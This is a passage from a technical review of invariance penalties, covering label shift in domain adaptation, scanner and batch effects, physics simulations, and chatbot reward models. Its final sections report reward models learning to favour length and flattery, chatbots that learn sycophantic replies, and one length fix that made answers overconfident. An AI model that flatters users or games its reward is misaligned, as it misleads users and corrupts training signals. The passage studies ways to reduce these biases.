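Johansson and colleagues therefore add a term to their own bound for the information that the map loses. An invertible map loses no information, so the term is zero, but such a map can't make non-overlapping domains overlap, which was the reason for learning a map. As a compromise, they suggest penalising representations from which a second network cannot rebuild the input.

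### When class frequencies differ

In Zhao and colleagues' example each label makes up half of both domains. If the frequencies differ, which is known as label shift, alignment does harm even with the best possible map. Zhao and colleagues prove that

e_S + e_T ≥ ½ (√JSD(labels) − √JSD(representations))²,

provided that the labels differ between domains at least as much as the representations do. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits. Making the representations more alike raises the bound, so with a small source error the target error has to grow.

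The bound is loose. In the earlier two-group example, with label frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7, the JSD of the labels is 0.119, so under perfect alignment the bound guarantees a total error of at least 0.06. The direct argument in that section gives 0.4. Unlike that argument, the new bound also covers partial alignment. It does not capture failures with other causes, and in the uniform example it is zero although the errors add up to 1.

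Zhao and colleagues then trained DANN to recognise digits, adapting between three datasets with different class frequencies: MNIST and USPS, which are handwritten, and SVHN, which comes from photographs. In all four adaptation tasks that they plot, target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in appearance, and the decline could have other causes. Johansson and colleagues isolated label shift better by using MNIST as the source and MNIST with some digits removed as the target. Every target image resembles source images, so ordinary training on the source should work well. DANN got steadily worse as they removed more digits.

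They repeated this with a target of digits drawn over photographs. DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were missing it eventually did no better than ordinary training. They also froze DANN's representation and fitted a new classifier to it with target labels. This classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The representation still contained the information about the digits, but it had put some target digits in regions that the source classifier assigns to other digits.

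Johansson and colleagues conclude that adaptation doesn't require the source and target distributions to be equal. If the source contains every kind of input that the target does, one can learn the right rule from enough data by weighting each source example by how much more common it is in the target than in the source. They propose measuring only the part of the target that the source covers poorly. Their measure is 0 in an illustration where the source covers the target completely and 0.33 in one where it doesn't, yet the MMD is larger in the first.

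### Aligning each class separately

One response to these results is to require the representation to have the same distribution in both domains within each class. This is conditional independence, which a perfect classifier satisfies whatever the class frequencies. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that under label shift, if no class's distribution of representations is a combination of the others', no map can align the domains both within each class and overall. This extends the two-label result from the section on marginal and conditional independence to any number of classes.

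The target has no labels, so most methods use the network's own predictions instead. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) lists several that do this with MMD, and conditional domain-adversarial networks (CDAN) give the adversary the product of the predictions and the representation. Predicted labels don't help in the uniform example. The source classifier would label every target point above ½ as 1, so the predicted classes would match the source classes exactly, but every predicted label would be wrong.

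Even with true class-wise alignment, a classifier trained on the source can do badly on the target if the classes overlap and their proportions change. Suppose the score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both domains, with mean 0 for class 0 and mean 2 for class 1. If the classes are equally common in the source, training puts the threshold at 1. If class 1 makes up only 10 per cent of the target, this threshold gives a target error of 15.9 per cent, worse than the 10 per cent from never predicting class 1. The best threshold is 2.10, with an error of 7.0 per cent. Luo and Ren prove that class-wise alignment together with the right class weights removes the problem, because every classifier's weighted source error then equals its target error. They also prove a converse, that the more the representation still depends on the domain within a class, the more the relation between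 representation and label must differ between domains.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had shown how to estimate such weights without target labels. The method assumes generalized label shift, meaning that class frequencies may differ between domains but the representation has the same distribution within each class. Ordinary label shift makes the same assumption about the raw inputs, which is implausible when the source images are computer-generated and the target images are photographs.

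Let C be the table of source frequencies for each pair of predicted and true labels, and let μ be the frequencies of the predicted labels on the target. If generalized label shift holds, then Cw = μ, where w gives the ratio of target to source frequency for each class. For example, suppose the source classes are balanced and the classifier labels 90 per cent of each correctly. If it predicts class 1 for 26 per cent of the target, the true share p of class 1 in the target satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p is 0.2. The weights are then 0.4 for class 1 and 1.6 for class 0.

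Their algorithm updates these estimates after each pass through the data and multiplies each source example's contribution to the adversary's loss by its class weight, so the adversary compares the target with source data reweighted to match the target's class frequencies. They tested the algorithm on standard data sets, and again after keeping only 30 per cent of the source examples from half of the classes.

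| Task | Source only | DANN | DANN with estimated weights | DANN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, unbalanced source | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA (synthetic to real images) | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, unbalanced source | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, unbalanced source | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

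On 100 further digit tasks with varying label shift, the weighted version beat DANN every time, and by more when the shift was larger. This is good evidence that label shift is a cause of DANN's failures. But the accuracies are each method's best on the test set at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels. The guarantee is also partly circular. The weights are right if the classes are already aligned, and aligning with the right weights aligns the classes only if each target class falls in the same region as the corresponding source class, which is not the case in the uniform example.

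### Benchmarks against ordinary training

Many benchmarks use a harder version of the problem, domain generalization. The model trains on several labelled domains and is tested on one from which it has seen no data, labelled or unlabelled, so the penalty aligns the training domains with each other. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the DomainBed benchmark, which standardised the evaluation of 14 algorithms on seven image data sets, showed that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists DomainBed's 2021 scores on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches: 85.5 per cent for ordinary training on the pooled domains, 86.2 for CORAL, 84.6 for MMD and 83.7 for DANN.

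The penalties do worse in more recent comparisons. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports these accuracies, all for ResNet-50 with settings chosen on the training domains.

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| CORAL | 83.5% | 66.0% | 43.8% | 39.2% | 58.1% |
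| DANN | 79.4% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 31.6% | 52.2% |
| MMD | 81.4% | 60.1% | 42.2% | 20.5% | 51.1% |

None of the three penalties beat ordinary training on any of the four data sets. CORAL, the mildest, came closest. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran CORAL and ordinary training and found them level on OfficeHome, where CORAL scored 67.3 per cent and ordinary training 67.1. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera images, CORAL scored 41.6 per cent and ordinary training 49.0, although CORAL was slightly ahead in the standard published figures.

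Unlabelled target data helps, but less than early papers suggested, because the penalty weight is hard to choose without target labels. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) used 51 shifts to compare 20 methods that don't train a deep network, and tuned them using only criteria that don't need target labels. Only two of the five criteria in its main analysis were satisfactory, and their correlations with target accuracy were 0.71 and 0.56. Even when either criterion had a near-perfect value, target accuracy could be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent.

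In their simulated data, when the inputs changed within each class, moving the source distribution onto the target by optimal transport raised accuracy from 66 to 82 per cent, as good as training on target labels. Under label shift, where only the class frequencies changed, the same method lowered accuracy from 85 to 57 per cent. On real data, simple linear alignments such as CORAL did best on average and rarely did harm.

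Large pretrained models have changed what the penalties can add. *PAS* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which the best pretraining beat the best adaptation methods even without any target data, and no adaptation method won on every benchmark. But pretraining has not solved the problem. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that fine-tune CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Their accuracy was close to perfect on images that CLIP had matched well with their labels before fine-tuning, but could be almost zero on those it had matched badly. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP only on natural images, or only on drawings and other renditions. It then generalised about as well as much smaller-scale models, so much of CLIP's robustness seems to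 come from having the test domains in its training data.

Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) tested DANN and MMD on frozen language models in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* They trained a small network on the models' representations of Yelp and Amazon reviews, then classified the sentiment of film reviews and financial news. On film reviews, no combination of penalties improved on ordinary training for any of the four models, and each model's scores were all within 0.006 of each other. The table gives the financial news results as macro F1, which averages over the two classes and is 1 for a perfect classifier. FinBERT is a small model pretrained on financial text, and the others are general-purpose models of different sizes.

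| Frozen model | No penalty | DANN | MMD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.442 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 4 billion | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.728 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8 billion | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.331 | 0.412 |
| FinBERT | 0.902 | 0.796 | 0.923 | 0.891 |

Tran and colleagues suggest that alignment helps a model that knows little about the target and harms one that already knows it well. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the financial test set has 93 sentences and most results come from a single run. The smallest model started below 0.38, the score for always answering "positive". The largest model scored 0.944 when Tran and colleagues adapted it to film reviews before financial news, and 0.428 when they applied the same three losses to financial news directly, so the order of training mattered more than any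 penalty. Their MMD kernel also had a bandwidth of 1 on a layer of 1,024 units, which is probably too narrow to have much effect.

The opposite approach is to tell the classifier which domain each image comes from. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) adds a short description of the domain, such as "a pencil sketch", to the image features from CLIP and two other families of pretrained models. On PACS, this beat ordinary pooled training in most configurations, though the gain was marginal for the largest models.

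### From simulation to measurement

Scientists often have labelled simulations and unlabelled measurements, the setting that domain adaptation assumes. CLAS12, a detector at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, records what happens when an electron beam hits a hydrogen target. Some collisions produce a Λ hyperon, a particle that decays into a proton and a pion. McEneaney and Vossen (2023), in *Domain-Adversarial Graph Neural Networks for Λ Hyperon Identification with CLAS12*, trained one network on 140,000 simulated events and a second, with a domain adversary, on the same events plus about 140,000 real ones. The real events have no labels, but the masses of the proton–pion pairs form a peak at 1.1157 GeV, so a fit to the peak gives the purity, the share of selected events that contain a Λ.

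| Selection | Purity in real data | Signal ÷ √(all selected events) | Distance between scores in simulation and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 0.195 | 34.1 | – |
| Ordinary network | 0.382 | 65.7 | 0.262 |
| Network with domain adversary | 0.354 | 42.1 | 0.217 |

The last column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The adversary made the network's output on simulation and on data more alike, but the network selected Λ hyperons less well. McEneaney and Vossen suggest that the features common to both domains may be less informative. Label shift is another possible cause. Half of the simulated training events contained a Λ, while the purity of the real sample was only about a fifth even near the peak. With these proportions, if the output had the same distribution in both domains, the error rates on simulation and data would add up to at least 0.3. Reweighting the simulated events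 to the expected share of Λ hyperons would test this explanation.

Astronomers face the same gap between simulations. *The Importance of Being Adaptable* (2025) describes a neural network that estimates the masses of galaxy clusters from their X-ray profiles. The network improved results by 17 per cent on Magneticum, the simulation it was trained on, but did 40 per cent worse on another simulation, IllustrisTNG. *HaloFlow II* (2026) trains a DANN or an MMD network to align the features of galaxies from different simulations, then uses the aligned features to estimate the mass of each galaxy's dark matter halo.

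Mass is a continuous label, so if one simulation contains more heavy halos than another, full alignment would remove some of the mass difference the network is supposed to measure. A penalty conditional on mass, such as CIRCE, would avoid this. Neither kind of penalty ensures that the real universe resembles the simulations. Ghosh and Nachman found the same limitation with particle simulators.

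## Scanners, laboratory batches and reward models

In domain adaptation the target data has no labels, so it is hard to tell whether a penalty has helped. Medical scans, gene measurements and the reward models used to train chatbots allow a better test, because researchers recorded the nuisance variable for every example and could check the result against something other than the penalty, such as a group of patients matched for age.

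### Age in brain scans

Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, trained a network to recognise HIV infection from the brain scans of 122 patients and 223 healthy controls. The nuisance variable was age. The patients were 51 on average and the controls 45, so a network could do fairly well just by detecting signs of ageing.

The confounder-free network (CF-Net) has an adversary that predicts age from the 4,096 values of an inner layer. The adversary is trained to maximise the squared correlation between true and predicted age, and the network is trained to reduce it. The goal is mean independence, which is weaker than full independence because it requires only that the average age be the same whatever the layer's values are. For example, a feature that separated 50-year-olds from an equal mix of 20- and 80-year-olds would satisfy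 it, since both groups have an average age of 50.

The adversary trains only on controls. If it also trained on patients, the network could remove age information only by removing some information about the disease, because the patients are older and HIV speeds up brain ageing. The representation can still depend on age among patients, just as a classifier can still depend on the nuisance variable among signal events when its adversary trains only on background events.

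To test the network, the researchers picked 122 controls with the same age distribution as the patients. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients and the accuracy on controls.

| Test group | Ordinary network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Matched for age | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Matched, younger half | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Matched, older half | 75.3% | 82.4% |

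The ordinary network identified only 36 per cent of the younger patients, as one would expect if it used youthful brain features as a sign of health. CF-Net identified 63 per cent. The gains in the matched group and its younger half were just significant at the 5 per cent level, and would not be after correcting for tests on four groups. Newly trained probes gave stronger evidence that CF-Net's features depended less on age. A probe trained on the ordinary network's features predicted the ages of held-out controls with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.12 for one trained on CF-Net's features.

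A second experiment shows how much the choice of group matters. The network predicted the sex of 674 adolescents from their brain scans, and the nuisance variable was a pubertal development score, which was higher in girls.

| Adversary trained on | Accuracy, matched for puberty | Accuracy, early puberty |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 87.3% | 79.5% |
| Boys and girls together | 83.3% | 74.1% |
| Girls only | 84.3% | 78.2% |
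| Boys only | 88.5% | 87.8% |

Training the adversary on everyone imposes marginal independence, which lowers accuracy because puberty and sex are correlated in these data. Training it on girls alone or on boys alone should, in theory, have worked. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two to the range of puberty scores, since few of the girls had low scores while the boys covered the whole range.

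In a third experiment, the network estimated a continuous label, children's age, from X-rays of their hands. Sex was the nuisance because the boys were 16 months older on average. When the researchers trained the adversary on a resampled set of 10,000 boys and 10,000 girls with matching ages, the average error fell from 13.8 months to 11.2. An adversary trained on all the children made little difference. Matching removes the link between age and sex, so the adversary no longer penalises a perfect predictor. But it does not enforce independence from sex at each age, because errors for young girls can offset opposite errors for older girls.

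### Scanners and hospitals

Scanners also differ from one another, and hospitals differ in the patients they scan. Leming, Das and Im (2023), in *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, trained an adversarial network on 17,076 brain scans from Massachusetts General Hospital to remove demographic and technical confounders. Detection of Alzheimer's disease improved, but they also excluded scans unlike the training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the adversary alone. *Dual adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for joint batch-effects removal* (2023) uses two adversaries, one for the hospital and one for the scanner.

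An older method, ComBat, estimates each scanner's effect by regression and removes it. *PANDA* (2026) points out that such corrections assume the scanner's effect is separable from the biology, an assumption that can fail. Its method needs no scanner labels and aligns the representation of a brain scan with patient information that does not depend on the MRI scanner, such as cognitive test scores.

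*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that a probe can identify the scanning site from brain-scan networks even before pretraining. Even random filters preserve much of what is in an image, so a successful probe does not show that training taught the network to recognise sites. An untrained network is a useful control. A failed probe does not prove that a correction worked, since a representation that has lost the anatomy would also have lost the site. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) argues that probe accuracy alone is not enough to judge a correction.

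### Laboratory batches

Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Readings differ systematically between laboratory runs because equipment, staff and other conditions vary. Biologists call these differences batch effects, and the batch is the nuisance variable.

The usual adversarial remedy uses three networks. An encoder compresses a cell's readings into a short representation, a decoder rebuilds the readings from the representation and the batch label, and an adversary tries to predict the batch from the representation alone. The encoder and decoder minimise

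L_rebuild − λL_r,

where L_rebuild is the error in the rebuilt readings and L_r is the adversary's loss. Since the decoder receives the batch label separately, the representation doesn't have to contain it. *Biologically relevant integration of transcriptomics profiles* (2025) applies this design to cancer samples, with Z as the origin of the sample: a cell line, a human tumour grown in an animal, or a patient.

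This loss doesn't use class labels, so it encourages marginal independence. That is harmless if every batch has the same mix of cells. *Revisiting batch effect correction* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by modelling the data as a mixture of two independent components, the observed batch and the unobserved biological state.

### When batch and condition coincide

Suppose that a disease raises a gene's reading by 4 and that the second of two runs raises every reading by 3.

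| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy cells | 10 | 13 |
| Diseased cells | 14 | 17 |

Subtracting each run's mean makes the average reading independent of the run. Independence within each condition requires comparing healthy cells only with healthy cells and diseased cells only with diseased cells. Each run has 100 cells, and the result depends on which cells went into which run.

| Healthy and diseased cells | Disease effect after marginal correction | Disease effect after correction within conditions |
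|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 in both runs | 4 | 4 |
| 80 and 20 in run 1, 20 and 80 in run 2 | 2.56 | 4 |
| 100 and 0 in run 1, 0 and 100 in run 2 | 0 | 7 |

In the second design, the run means are 10.8 and 16.2, and the gap of 5.4 consists of 3 from the run and 2.4 from the disease. The marginal correction removes both. In the third design, the run and the disease are the same variable. The marginal correction removes the disease effect along with the run effect, while the correction within conditions leaves the whole gap of 7 because each condition appears in only one run. No penalty can recover the disease effect of 4, because the data would look the same if the disease had no effect and the second run added 7.

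*Disentangling batch effects and biological signals across conditions in single-cell transcriptome* (2026) notes that batch-correction methods often remove real differences between healthy and diseased cells, because laboratories tend to sample and process the two in separate batches.

*Liam tackles complex multimodal single-cell data integration challenges* (2024) shows on real data how the choice of Z matters. The researchers raised the adversary's weight from 1 to 1,000. When Z was the replicate, a repeat of the experiment under the same conditions, higher weights mixed the replicates better, and differences between conditions survived over a wide range of weights. Those differences gradually disappeared as the weight grew when Z was the individual sample.

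Even with the right Z, a strong adversary can remove biological signal. *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects* (2025) tested three difficult combinations (different species, laboratory-grown organoids with real tissue, and whole cells with isolated nuclei) and found shortcomings in adversarial training. Label shift may be one reason, if the sources contain cell types in different proportions. The paper proposes combining a more flexible model of the representation's distribution with a cycle-consistency loss, which penalizes changes in a cell's representation when the cell is translated into the other source. In the paper's evaluation, this method removed more of the batch effect and still preserved the biology well.

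### Length and flattery in reward models

Developers of chatbots often train them with a reward model, which gives each answer a score. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores r such that

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. People often prefer longer answers, which tend to be more complete, and answers that agree with them. The reward model may therefore learn to reward length or flattery even when the answer is no better, and the chatbot will learn to produce longer or more flattering answers.

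Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, added an MMD penalty to reward model training, citing counterfactual invariance as the goal. For a nuisance such as length, they sort the answers into bins and add up the MMDs between the scores in every pair of bins. One version pools all answers, and the other, which they call conditional, applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

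To test for flattery, they built a data set of 1,727 examples in which the user suggests an answer to a question. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer with 80 per cent probability and in front of the rejected answer with 20 per cent probability. After training a chatbot against each reward model, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

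| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 answers |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.7% |
| Marginal MMD | 62.6% |
| Conditional MMD | 19.8% |

They chose marginal independence because in their causal diagram the answer determines the preference. But in this test they added the phrase after they knew which answer was preferred, so the label caused the feature. Under the theory of Veitch and colleagues, that case calls for the conditional penalty. The marginal penalty also conflicts with accuracy. About 80 per cent of the answers with the phrase are preferred, against 20 per cent of those without it, so a classifier whose predictions were fully marginally independent of the phrase would misclassify at least 30 per cent of answers.

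The conditional version was not always better. In another test, the reward models learned to judge the sentiment of reviews, and a concept such as food was associated with positive ratings in the training data. Bias measures how far mentioning the concept shifts the prediction (0 is ideal), and accuracy is measured on reviews that don't mention it. Both are averages over three concepts, using the absolute value of each bias.

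| Reviews | No penalty: bias, accuracy | Marginal: bias, accuracy | Conditional: bias, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9, 69% | 3.8, 97% | 0.6, 98% |
| IMDB | 18.2, 74% | 11.7, 88% | 6.2, 61% |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9, 59% | 2.3, 58% | 1.8, 84% |

The conditional penalty reduced bias most on all three data sets but lowered accuracy on IMDB by 13 points. Its weight was three times as large on IMDB as on the other two, which may partly explain the loss. In a test of discrimination by age, race and gender, the marginal penalty did best, with an average discrimination score of 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional penalty and 0.121 without a penalty. On length, the researchers' models generally did better than a plain reward model with a deduction for long answers.

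### Later tests and criticism

Two later papers retested the MMD penalty while proposing their own methods. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses an HSIC penalty to split the representation into a part that depends on the nuisance and a part that does not, and computes the reward from the second part. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also splits the representation, but without naming a nuisance. It computes the reward from one part and trains an adversary to remove information about the reward from the other. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the right answer.

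| Test | No penalty | MMD penalty | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues: flattery, worst case | 47% | 54% | 63% |
| Ng and colleagues: concept, worst case | 31% | 34% | 60% |
| Yang and colleagues: flattery, familiar data | 59.2% | 67.1% | 70.6% |
| Yang and colleagues: flattery, new data | 53.9% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
| Yang and colleagues: length, familiar data | 67.9% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
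| Yang and colleagues: length, new data | 83.0% | 83.6% | 85.6% |

The MMD penalty helped in all six tests, but by less than the original results suggest. On the concept test it was still worse than guessing. Researchers with competing methods ran these comparisons, and Ng and colleagues used a much smaller language model than the original paper, so the small gains may partly be due to how the tests were set up.

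Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that the MMD penalty is too restrictive and could make the scores of different groups collapse together. They say it penalizes the difference between preferred and rejected answers, which would destroy the reward model, but the published penalty compares groups of answers binned by the nuisance. Their own penalty estimates the mutual information between the network's last layer and the difference in the nuisance within a pair, such as which answer is longer. This estimate is an upper bound on the dependence if its auxiliary network is accurate, whereas an ordinary adversary gives a lower bound.

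A more serious difficulty is that the MMD penalty pools scores from different prompts, which share no common scale. As *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out, a reward model learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss.

Suppose one prompt has answers of 30 and 40 words and another has answers of 300 and 400 words. For each prompt, the model scores the longer answer 1 and the shorter one 0. If answers under 100 words go in one bin and the rest in another, each bin contains one score of 0 and one of 1. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the model always scores the longer answer higher. Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

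Demir and colleagues use a penalty to reduce race and gender bias in reward models. They take about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's race or gender, and rewrite the answers to one prompt to fit the other. They then score both sets of answers under the same prompt and penalise the difference in average reward. They report smaller differences between groups with no loss of overall quality.

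Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a chatbot with a deduction for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change without the deduction. The deduction is not an independence penalty, but the same risk applies to any method that controls one nuisance at a time. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring several features on the answers that the trained chatbot produces, since these can differ from the answers used to check the reward model. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

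### Z must be measured, and must vary within each class

Training with an adversary or an MMD penalty requires a value of Z for every example. Age and laboratory run are easy to record, but a chatbot can exploit patterns that nobody thought to list, as the rise in confidence shows. Methods that don't use Z rely on other information, such as the cognitive scores in *PANDA*, or on the assumption that a split representation will separate quality from everything irrelevant.

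Z must also vary within each class, or at least within the class on which the penalty acts. The size of the rarest combination of class and Z, such as girls with low puberty scores or healthy cells in the second run, is what counts. In the flattery data, only about 345 of the 1,727 preferred answers lacked the phrase. If every preferred answer had contained it and no rejected answer had, the reward model could not have learned whether people preferred the right answer or the flattery. A stronger penalty can't make up for missing combinations, but collecting even a few examples of them can help.
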